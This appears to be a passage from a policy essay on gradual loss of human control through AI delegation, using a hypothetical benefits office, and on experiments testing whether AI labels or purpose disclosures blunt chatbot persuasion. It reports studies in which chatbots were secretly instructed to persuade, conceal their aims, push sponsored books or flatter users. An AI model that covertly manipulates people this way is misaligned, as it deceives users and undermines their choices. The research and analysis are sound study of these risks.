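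Comparing each year with the start would fix this rule, which would then require a reassessment in year 2. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and one of the open research questions Kulveit and colleagues list is at what point human influence becomes critically weak. The calculation also counts all decisions equally. The 80% fall would overstate the loss of control if the agency delegated trivial decisions first and kept the 197 most important ones. It might understate the loss if a program chose which decisions to leave to people, as at stage 4 of the benefits office.

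A better threshold would not help if reviewers asked the wrong question. They would normally compare the cost, speed and accuracy of a program with those of the officers it would replace, and the program might well be the better choice on those measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that simple cost-benefit analyses could push institutions towards AI decision-makers without anyone intending harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the same point about institutions that come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck.

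An office that replaces staff with an automated system keeps the whole saving, but the state also comes to depend slightly less on its citizens, which affects everyone. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor on its own. By the same comparison, better reviews inside each office might not be enough, because a factory that measures its emissions accurately can still have little reason to cut them if its competitors do not.

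Machines may also take over the reviews. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that organisations may turn to AI auditors as AI systems produce work and audit trails that people find difficult to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that human control of military systems will decrease so subtly that people might not notice until they have already ceded their authority.

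### When everyone knows

If this view is right, people could know about every substitution and still be unable to stop their combined effect. Suppose two insurers both employ people to assess claims. If one openly automates the work, it saves €30 per policy and can cut its price by €20. Most of its customers would prefer that both firms kept their assessors, but no single customer can bring that about by paying €20 more. The other insurer then has to automate or lose its business. Fully and honestly labelling every policy would not change either firm's incentives.

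The label would help if enough customers paid the extra €20, or if it led parliament to require human assessors at both firms. But a national law would not solve the same problem between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some states gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' say, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose citizens had the least influence. Christiano likewise expected that states that "put on the brakes" would fall behind economically and militarily.

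David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the approach of a world war. He also expects that keeping people in important roles will come to look irresponsible. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon will seem to be risking its patients' lives. In that case, even people who want to preserve human control would have a moral reason to give some of it up.

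Duvenaud thinks the best hope is AI systems that are loyal to their users and could warn people and help them organise. But he doubts that governments and companies would let the public use systems that were truly effective at organising against them.

The two insurers might agree to keep their assessors, but neither could trust the agreement without a way to check that the other was complying. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the same problem with proposals for an international halt to AI development, where without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

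Secrecy also prevents customers from rewarding an insurer that keeps its assessors. If both firms put a person's name on their letters, a customer willing to pay €20 more for human judgement cannot tell which firm provides it. The firm that employs people then bears the extra cost without gaining any extra business. And nobody can add up substitutions that organisations hide. The agency in the calculation could compare each year with the start because it knew how many decisions it had delegated, but an estimate of the share of major decisions that AI makes across a whole economy would depend on thousands of organisations reporting honestly.

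Supporters of disclosure rely on courts, parliaments and voters to act on what they learn. Kulveit and colleagues question whether those institutions would remain able and willing to do so.

### Whether another institution would compensate

Many people reply to this argument that another institution will make up for the loss. If wages disappear, the state can tax AI companies and distribute the money. If the state stops responding to citizens, voters can replace the government, or a culture that values human dignity can restrain it. Kulveit has compared these replies to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea is always under a different shell. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but each relies on an institution that would also have less need of people.

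Using one institution to make up for lost human control in another can weaken people's control over the first. Taxing AI and distributing the proceeds would protect people's incomes, but they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would then rely on the state's continued goodwill. If the state also regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what voters see. Giving voters more direct power over the state would reduce that danger, but it would make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate them.

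Institutions can also pass harm to one another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to lobby against limits on AI, and success would give them more money to lobby with.

The reply shows that naming another institution is not enough, but it does not prove that no institution could compensate. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco despite the industry's money. If a state still depended on its citizens for ten years after employers had stopped needing them, it would have those ten years to protect them. The argument is therefore strongest if the economy, culture and the state all stop depending on people at about the same time.

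Other critics doubt the economic part of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds it unconvincing as stated, because some people would still own capital and receive a large income from it after wages disappeared. These people would keep considerable power, although the essay concedes that they would be a small fraction of the population. The objection might not reassure people without savings. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the mechanisms themselves on sociological grounds.

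Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and because the rules would work poorly unless most countries adopted them. They also propose faster and more representative forms of democracy, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of other machines. These delegates would themselves be a substitution, which people could accept only if they thought they could delegate a decision without losing control of it.

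## The case that delegation need not cost people control

Someone who hires an accountant gives up dozens of small decisions about her tax return, but she usually becomes more likely to file it correctly and on time. People who accept delegation think automated systems can serve the public similarly. Some argue that control means reaching one's goals, however much of the work others do. Others expect societies to resist long before they lose anything permanently. Still others point out that nobody had much control over the officials whom software replaces. Any of these arguments could fail without weakening the rest.

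### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers who warn about losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and buying a lottery ticket does not give anyone control over winning. A farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook, so the harvest alone does not give him control over whether he eats. Control in this sense depends on what people can get done, and only indirectly on which machines obey them.

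On this account, control has four requirements:

1. People can set goals and reset them. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can change her route or book a later flight, and still have her holiday. If she refuses to change anything, she may lose the whole trip.
2. A working loop connects sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again.
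3. The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety" in 1956. A boiler that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Unused capacity doesn't count, so a powerful boiler locked on a low setting may fail too.
4. The goals of the parts support the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays a bonus for parcels that drivers scan at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels, keep them and collect the bonus.

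Control is always relative to a person or group and to a goal. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company can get parcels to people on time without deciding how its drivers brake or unload.

### Giving up the case to keep the goal

Suppose the benefits office aims to decide every claim within a week, and a recession raises the number of claims from 1,000 a day to 1,500. The 20 officers at stage 1 can still decide only 1,000 a day, so the backlog grows by 500 claims a day. After 20 working days, a new claimant must wait ten working days before an officer opens the file. At stage 4, if the program still closes 95% of claims, it leaves 75 exceptions a day, which two officers can decide at 9 minutes each.

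The stage 1 office has more control over each claim but less over whether claimants get their money in time to pay the rent. Delegation reverses this. Chin and colleagues relate such cases to what the philosopher Di Nucci calls the "control paradox", in which an institution may have to give up some control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers will probably get worse research.

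Giving the parts of a system more freedom also gives them more ways to do things nobody wanted. The office could make its program safer by having it refer every claim with irregular income to an officer. But a recession makes irregular incomes more common, so this rule would send officers the most claims when they had the least time to review them.

A loss of control at a lower level can also spread upwards if it grows too large, just as the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but the iceberg opened five. If the benefits program misreads late wages and the office notices within a week, it can reopen the claims and pay what it owes. But if the error goes unnoticed for years, the office fails to achieve the goal for which it gave up control of individual claims.

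Chin and colleagues therefore recommend delegating in small, reversible steps, much as an employer promotes staff, and reversing a step if a system does worse than whatever it replaced. They would start with routine operational tasks, where mistakes show quickly. The flaws in a bad strategy can take years to appear, so for strategic decisions they would use AI to supply analysis and leave the choice of goals to people. The AI advisors that assess matters before the Emirati Cabinet work at this strategic level, where errors are hardest to see.

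### Losing control to ordinary software

The same four requirements explain why people can lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, an AI that greatly surpasses human ability. If any one of the requirements is not met, people lose some control, even if no machine gains any. For example, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. Courts have to deal with fake evidence that AI makes easy to produce but that is still hard to check, so they could receive more of it than they can handle.

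Another of Chin and colleagues' examples is a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase that rhymed with an existing tumbler slogan. The promotion, called "Tank Day", fell on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, and many people thought the new slogan mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost their job. The tool had done roughly what staff asked, but it lacked the background knowledge that employers expect a person to have.

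Delegation can also make separate failures happen together. Twenty officers are unlikely to share a blind spot, but if hundreds of agencies relied on one model, they could all make the same mistake on the same day. In late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces.

The definition leaves open whose goals count, which matters for claimants. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that a government can strengthen its own control at the people's expense. An office that clears its backlog on time may count as fully in control even if a claimant has no way to get a wrong refusal changed.

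They also allow observers to infer an institution's goals from its behaviour, which is risky when the institution has drifted from its original goals. An office that now puts speed before relieving hardship would look successful, unless it had published its goals before it automated. The definition covers only half of meaningful human control, because it does not require anyone to answer for the result.

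### When more control is worse

In 2022, the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged a common assumption in the debate, that people should want as much control as they can get. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, but control over other people is often bad, with slavery as the extreme case, so some forms of control over AI may also be undesirable. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have considerable but limited control over AI.

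Under Nyholm's distinction, the benefits office's control over its own program is a little like self-control, while an officer's control over a claimant is power over another person. The Dutch student-grant officers who judged applicants by their cars had a good deal of that power. Replacing such an officer with a fair rule reduces it, which can be a gain even though a person now makes fewer decisions. But a minister who can change every refusal by altering one program has acquired a form of control that claimants have good reason to fear.

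### Societies that push back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that gradual loss of control deserves attention but doubts that it would happen smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh for modelling reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, but not balancing feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. He argues that people in these scenarios are largely onlookers, although major technological changes have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

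Balancing feedback can change where a process ends as well as how fast it gets there. The invented agency that delegated 15% of its remaining decisions each year left people with about 197 of the original 1,000 after ten years. Suppose that public pressure also makes it hand back, each year, 10% of the decisions it had already delegated. If people make *H* decisions a day this year, next year they will make:

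0.85 × *H* + 0.10 × (1,000 − *H*)

After ten years, people still make about 434 decisions. The number never falls below 400, because at that level the agency would delegate 60 decisions a year and return 60 to people.

Jedlička describes several processes that could create this pressure:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. A false rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effect may be the same whether or not AI caused them.
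- **Mobilisation.** Beliefs have political effects when people organise around them. Many of the workers whom AI displaces are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than those displaced by earlier machines.
- **Divergence between countries.** The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over deployment. A uniform worldwide slide therefore seems unlikely.
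- **Reactance.** Psychologists use this term for the urge to restore a freedom that someone appears to be taking away. A system that constantly tells people what to do may provoke resistance even if its advice is good.

People might even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect an AI breakthrough. A prediction that AI will disempower people could then prove false because it frightened them into preventing that outcome.

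### What resistance has to overcome

Supporters of the gradual-disempowerment argument have several replies, some of which draw on Jedlička's own material. The most basic is that people resist a loss only if they notice it, and a claimant whose letter still has an officer's name on it doesn't see a new system to resent.

Resistance also has to succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that revolts such as the Luddites' breaking of power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the Swing rioters' attacks on threshing machines in the 1830s often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also accepts that suppressing an uprising may strengthen a government, and that past escapes from dangerous technologies are weak evidence that people will escape the next one. Automated policing, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to limit protest, would make suppression easier.

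Some social processes that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios neglect could make the losses harder to reverse. An early technical choice can become very expensive to undo, as when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846. People may become attached to AI companions, and workers whose wages depend on AI companies would have reasons to defend them. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" as a powerful political bloc.

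Differences between countries offer limited protection if competition forces cautious countries to copy the others.

The pressure may also weaken as people lose influence. If the agency handed back only 1% of its delegated decisions each year, the number people make would eventually settle at about 63. The outcome then depends on how strong the reaction is and whether it lasts. Jedlička estimates neither, and he says he has not worked out when each process would be decisive. His critique is therefore strong against the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but weaker against the possibility that people resist for decades and still lose. He allows that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

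### People as the baseline

The officials whom software replaces also carry out the public's will imperfectly. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), an article in the Duke Law Journal, argues that human brains and government procedures already work algorithmically, and that these human algorithms are arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) notes that people often prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally forecast more accurately and make better decisions toward a specified goal.

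*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between releasing someone on a personal bond and requiring a secured bond with cash bail.

The researchers first set aside decisions that no good simple model could explain. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, they could reproduce at least 85% of the remaining decisions with a small decision tree, which applies at most five tests in a row to facts such as age or pending cases. But the magistrates' trees differed. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

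Some of this inconsistency may come from facts missing from the court's data, since cases that look alike on paper can differ in the courtroom. But missing facts should lower both figures, so much of the gap between 76% and 55% probably reflects who was on duty, unless the magistrates heard systematically different kinds of cases.

Automation could give citizens more say here. Voters have no practical way to change the private habits of 21 magistrates, which may not be written down anywhere. If a short formula can capture most of what a magistrate does, a legislature could debate it, publish it and apply it to everyone. Researchers could test it before it affected anyone, and a later legislature could amend it in a day. In the benefits office, the same reform would stop a claimant's income from depending on which of 20 officers opened her file.

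Manchanda and colleagues want people to remain available when a formula is wrong, the data contain an error or the circumstances are unusual, and they do not propose replacing judges. They also oppose using complicated or proprietary "black boxes" in criminal justice, so their evidence supports using a short public formula much more than it supports using a language model that nobody can read as a set of rules.

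### What a written rule leaves out

Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the best reply to this argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They accept that people decide badly, but object that automated decisions often rely too heavily on things that are easy to count, which changes what is being decided. A program that predicts repayment from income and postcode isn't doing quite the same task as an officer who asks whether a family is in hardship. They add that machines can draw attention away from problems with the underlying decision. An office may spend years comparing the accuracy of officers and software without asking whether its rule on irregular incomes is sensible.

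The bail study gives this reply some support. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good models. Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of these decisions and found that every one involved a data or form error, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the data did not contain. In some of these cases, the magistrate seemed inconsistent but was using information that a program with the same data would have missed.

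Written rules can fail in the same way even when they state the law correctly. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers Avola, a program that supports benefits caseworkers. If the program receives out-of-date information about a citizen, it may wrongly recommend a refusal, and a caseworker may accept the recommendation because she thinks the program simply applies the law. An auditor who tested the rules with invented claims would not find this error, because the invented data would not be out of date.

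Writing a rule down can also move judgement somewhere less visible. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, finds that some systems turn experienced officials' rules of thumb into explicit, repeatable steps. This can make decisions more consistent, but it also changes how staff reason. Systems that rank or flag cases influence the outcome earlier, by directing officials' attention. As Cofone and Strandburg point out, the public typically sees a system's outputs but not the judgements, compromises or omissions behind them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook, argues that AI, like rule by human experts, promises efficient, evidence-based decisions but can make them harder to question than experts' decisions are.

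Comparing automated systems with human officials shows that replacing an official does not always take control away from citizens. But citizens gain control only if they can read the rule, correct the data and get the rule changed.

### What would have to be true in the benefits office

Delegation preserves control over the office's goals only if the director can change those goals and change the program to match. She must also learn about wrong refusals from sources other than the program's own reports, such as appeals and a sample of reopened claims. She needs a fallback too, because an office that can promise payment within a week only while its software works has little control over that promise. If the program failed for a five-day week at stage 4, two officers working at 9 minutes a claim could decide only 500 of the 5,000 claims that arrived.

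Public resistance can protect claimants only if they know the program exists and can put pressure on someone with the authority to restrict it. The office must also still have officers who know how to judge a claim, so that it can hand decisions back to them.

The comparison with human officers depends on how the office worked before and what it installs. If the 20 officers treated similar claimants very differently, replacing them with a short published rule could give claimants more consistency and influence, provided that someone had time to correct false data and hear unusual cases. If the officers were consistent, replacing them with software that even the office's director could not explain would leave voters with rules they could not read, though the officers' habits had also been hard for them to change.

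## Does knowing that a machine is the source reduce its influence?

One reason to tell a benefits claimant that a program handled her case is that she can then give the result less weight. Experiments so far provide little evidence that disclosure has this effect. Telling people that a machine is the source usually makes no measurable difference to how much it changes their opinions. Telling them what the machine's operator wants it to achieve halved its influence in one experiment but barely reduced it in others. Nearly all of this research concerns persuasion, however, so it may not apply to a benefits letter, which only announces a decision.

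### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

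The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The AI label could therefore have reduced the effect by almost a fifth without the experiment detecting it, but probably not by more. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

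The messages relied on facts and evidence, which may persuade people no matter who presents them. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have offset some distrust. Gallegos and colleagues add that their results reflect Americans' attitudes in 2024, which could change.

Labeling an article as AI-generated can make readers trust it less without changing their position on its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The page looked like BBC News, and half the participants saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and interest in the policy by 3.2%, but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

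This sample was better than most, because the survey company recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses rather than volunteers. But the experiment covered only one article and one policy. The loss of perceived accuracy was also smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the loss may shrink as the technology becomes more familiar.

### Labels in conversation

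A chatbot can answer objections, which a written message can't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested whether labels help people resist a chatbot's arguments. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, days before Article 50's duty to identify chatbots took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy.

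One group saw no label. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner above and below the messages during it. A third group saw the same badge and was also told the chatbot's purpose and instructions. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the label, and only 6.3 points when people also knew the purpose and instructions.

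An ordinary significance test cannot show that a label has no effect, because an experiment that is too small can also miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they chose 3.7 points in either direction as the smallest difference they would treat as important, then tested whether the results ruled out differences larger than that. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the AI label moved 0.06 points more than people who saw none, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.97 points less to 2.08 points more. The whole interval lies within the 3.7-point limits, so the label may have had some effect, but not one large enough to count as important by the researchers' standard.

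They think this is because the label told people what they already knew. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

People who mistake a machine for a person provide a better test of whether knowing the source matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a language model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers told some participants that the model was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, and the description made no significant difference to either drop. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later referred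 to their partner in clearly human terms, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Participants' confidence in these theories fell by about 7 points when they knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 points when they believed they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected a machine to seem more neutral. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this rating statistically accounted for much of the difference between the two drops.

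Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which weakens the comparison because anyone suspicious enough to notice may also have been harder to persuade. The excluded people were similar to the rest in starting beliefs, age and education, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The subject may matter too, since people have more at stake in their health than in an old assassination. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports other experiments in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

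For the benefits office, the more relevant comparison is with a message that people believe a human wrote. Gallegos and colleagues treat an unlabelled message as the normal baseline, because human writing seldom carries a label. But the claimant's letter carries an officer's name, so telling her that a program made the decision would correct a false belief, not just fill a gap in her knowledge. If the COVID-19 result applies to official letters, the officer's name gives the program's decisions credibility they would otherwise lack. If the result from Boissin and colleagues applies, the name has little effect on whether she believes the decision, but it still misleads her about whom to ask.

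### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Asking people whether an article seems accurate prompts them to think about its source, while a question about whether they support a basic income turns their attention to money, work and fairness. The form of the content also matters. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph of a flood is evidence that the flood happened only if somebody took it, whereas learning that software wrote an argument for letting colleges pay athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

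Prior knowledge may well explain why the chatbot label failed in Britain, where almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, but it can't fully explain the American result. Among Americans who read an unlabelled message, only 31% thought an AI had written it, and 39% thought a person had. The label therefore gave many readers new information, yet they responded to the argument in the same way.

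An AI label can have opposite effects on true and false content. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight AI-written posts about health and food. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. A red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" appeared at random. It lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised that of the false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a good explanation.

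A simpler possible explanation is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that readers found credible and false posts that readers doubted, so this loss of confidence would have pulled both ratings towards the middle. Either way, the label made readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. The study covered only two topics, and Lin and Zhang think China's favourable attitudes to AI may have influenced the result.

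A label's effect also depends on what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles. Believing that a machine had written a profile lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and machine writing. The paper also cites research which found that when only some items carry a warning that they are disputed, people find the others more believable. If one benefits office labelled its automated letters and another didn't, claimants might trust the second office's letters more than before.

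Finally, most experiments pay people to have one conversation about one subject, unlike ordinary chatbot use at home. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views.

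The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of participants in this group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. If the instructions affected only the other 60%, those people moved by about 0.057 standard deviations on average, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The experiment did not test the effect of a label, since everyone knew they were using an AI. But it suggests that one-off experiments exaggerate how much influence a chatbot has in daily life, and therefore how much influence a disclosure could remove. However, participants chose their own topics, whereas a claimant who asks an office's chatbot about the refusal of her claim has already raised the subject on which the office may want to steer her.

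### Telling people the machine's purpose

In the British experiment, telling participants the chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive, while telling them only that it was an AI did not. The third group's card stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would defend and quoted the instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Compared with the AI label alone, this reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. Participants looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and felt more manipulated, but they were not significantly angrier.

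Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested several disclosures together. All participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the reduction must have come from something more specific, but the experiment can't show whether that was the stated goal, the method or the order to conceal it. They used one chatbot and one style of persuasion, and chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade. People might also stop paying attention to such a card after seeing it many times. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas people in ordinary life could read the card and leave.

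A warning about a chatbot's political bias had a smaller effect in the United States. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 people's misconceptions about economics. Telling participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, but most of the effect remained. ChatGPT's corrections were accurate, so a warning that helps people resist manipulation can also make them less likely to correct their mistakes.

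Two other experiments found much less protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Warning chatbot users about the promotion and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced their figure to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the sample size, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but the chatbot would still be far more influential than the search page.

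In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal disputes. Their 2,610 participants described a real conflict to a chatbot that had been instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made participants trust it a little less, but left them about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The confidence intervals rule out an effect on these beliefs as large, in standard deviations, as the effect of purpose disclosure in Britain.

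The difference may depend on whether people want to resist. Learning that a chatbot works for a political opponent gives someone a reason to argue with it. She has less reason to argue with a machine that offers what she wants, such as a book or reassurance that a quarrel was not her fault. This is only a plausible explanation, because no experiment has compared these situations directly.

People may also notice how a machine is influencing them and follow it anyway. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that favoured a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a person's background and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more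 correct or trustworthy. An office that judged its program's influence by surveying people's trust in it would have missed this change.

### Honest reports and audits

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose works only if the operator tells the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's exact instructions because they had written them. A shop that wants its chatbot to steer customers away from refunds could describe the purpose as "helping customers with their orders", which is vague enough to be defensible. Customers are unlikely to discover the omission. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intentions, it still got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

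British participants who knew the chatbot's purpose also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. If disclosure were voluntary, a campaign that disclosed its chatbot's purpose would lose both influence and goodwill to one that didn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that purpose disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model, because these require advertisers to name the sponsor and, for targeted adverts, to explain how they selected the recipients.

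An auditor would need to compare the published purpose with the instructions in use, and then test what the system does. Testing is necessary because a developer can train a preference into a model without writing it in any instruction. For the shop's chatbot, an auditor could submit hundreds of invented complaints from customers who are owed a refund and count how many replies mention that they can claim one. If the benefits office published that its program exists "to reduce overpayments", an auditor could check whether it searches as thoroughly for underpayments.

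### Contesting a decision

None of these experiments measured whether people can contest a decision, which matters more to a claimant than how sceptical she feels. A more honest letter could still help her even if the words "a computer program decided this" did not change her opinion of the refusal, because she might then know to check the data the program used.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many people with a real case contest the decision, and succeed, after being told that a machine made it. The nearest evidence comes from surveys. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* found respondents slightly more likely to turn to legal processes over a bad decision by an algorithm than one by a human. This is mildly encouraging for disclosure, but answering a survey question takes much less time, money and confidence than bringing a case.

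*Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports another survey, of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, about AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than others, and a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly. Trust is an awkward measure here because recipients who trust the program can be worse off if they accept a wrong refusal instead of appealing it.

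Knowing about a right of appeal is often not enough, because people also need a working procedure for using it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of people whose posts social media platforms had removed. Some of the 230 who appealed said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. Another 245 did not appeal, some because they didn't know how or expected no reply.

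### An experiment that would settle the question

The benefits office could find out by randomly assigning different letters to people whose claims the program had refused. Four versions would separate the effects of the machine's identity, the reason for the refusal and access to an officer.

| Letter | What it contains | What an increase in corrected mistakes would show |
|---|---|---|
| A | The present text with an officer's name | None; this is the baseline |
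| B | A statement that a program decided and no officer read the claim | Knowing the source helps by itself |
| C | The text of B, with the program's purpose and the reason for the refusal | People need to know what to dispute |
| D | The text of C, with the number of an officer who can reopen the claim | People need somebody with authority |

After the deadline for appeals, officers who did not know which letter each person had received would decide every claim again and pay anyone the program had wrongly refused. They would wait until then so that the office would not discover a mistake and still leave the person unpaid. The main measure would be the share of wrong refusals that claimants had already overturned themselves. The researchers would also count appeals against correct refusals, because these take officers' time and raise false hopes.

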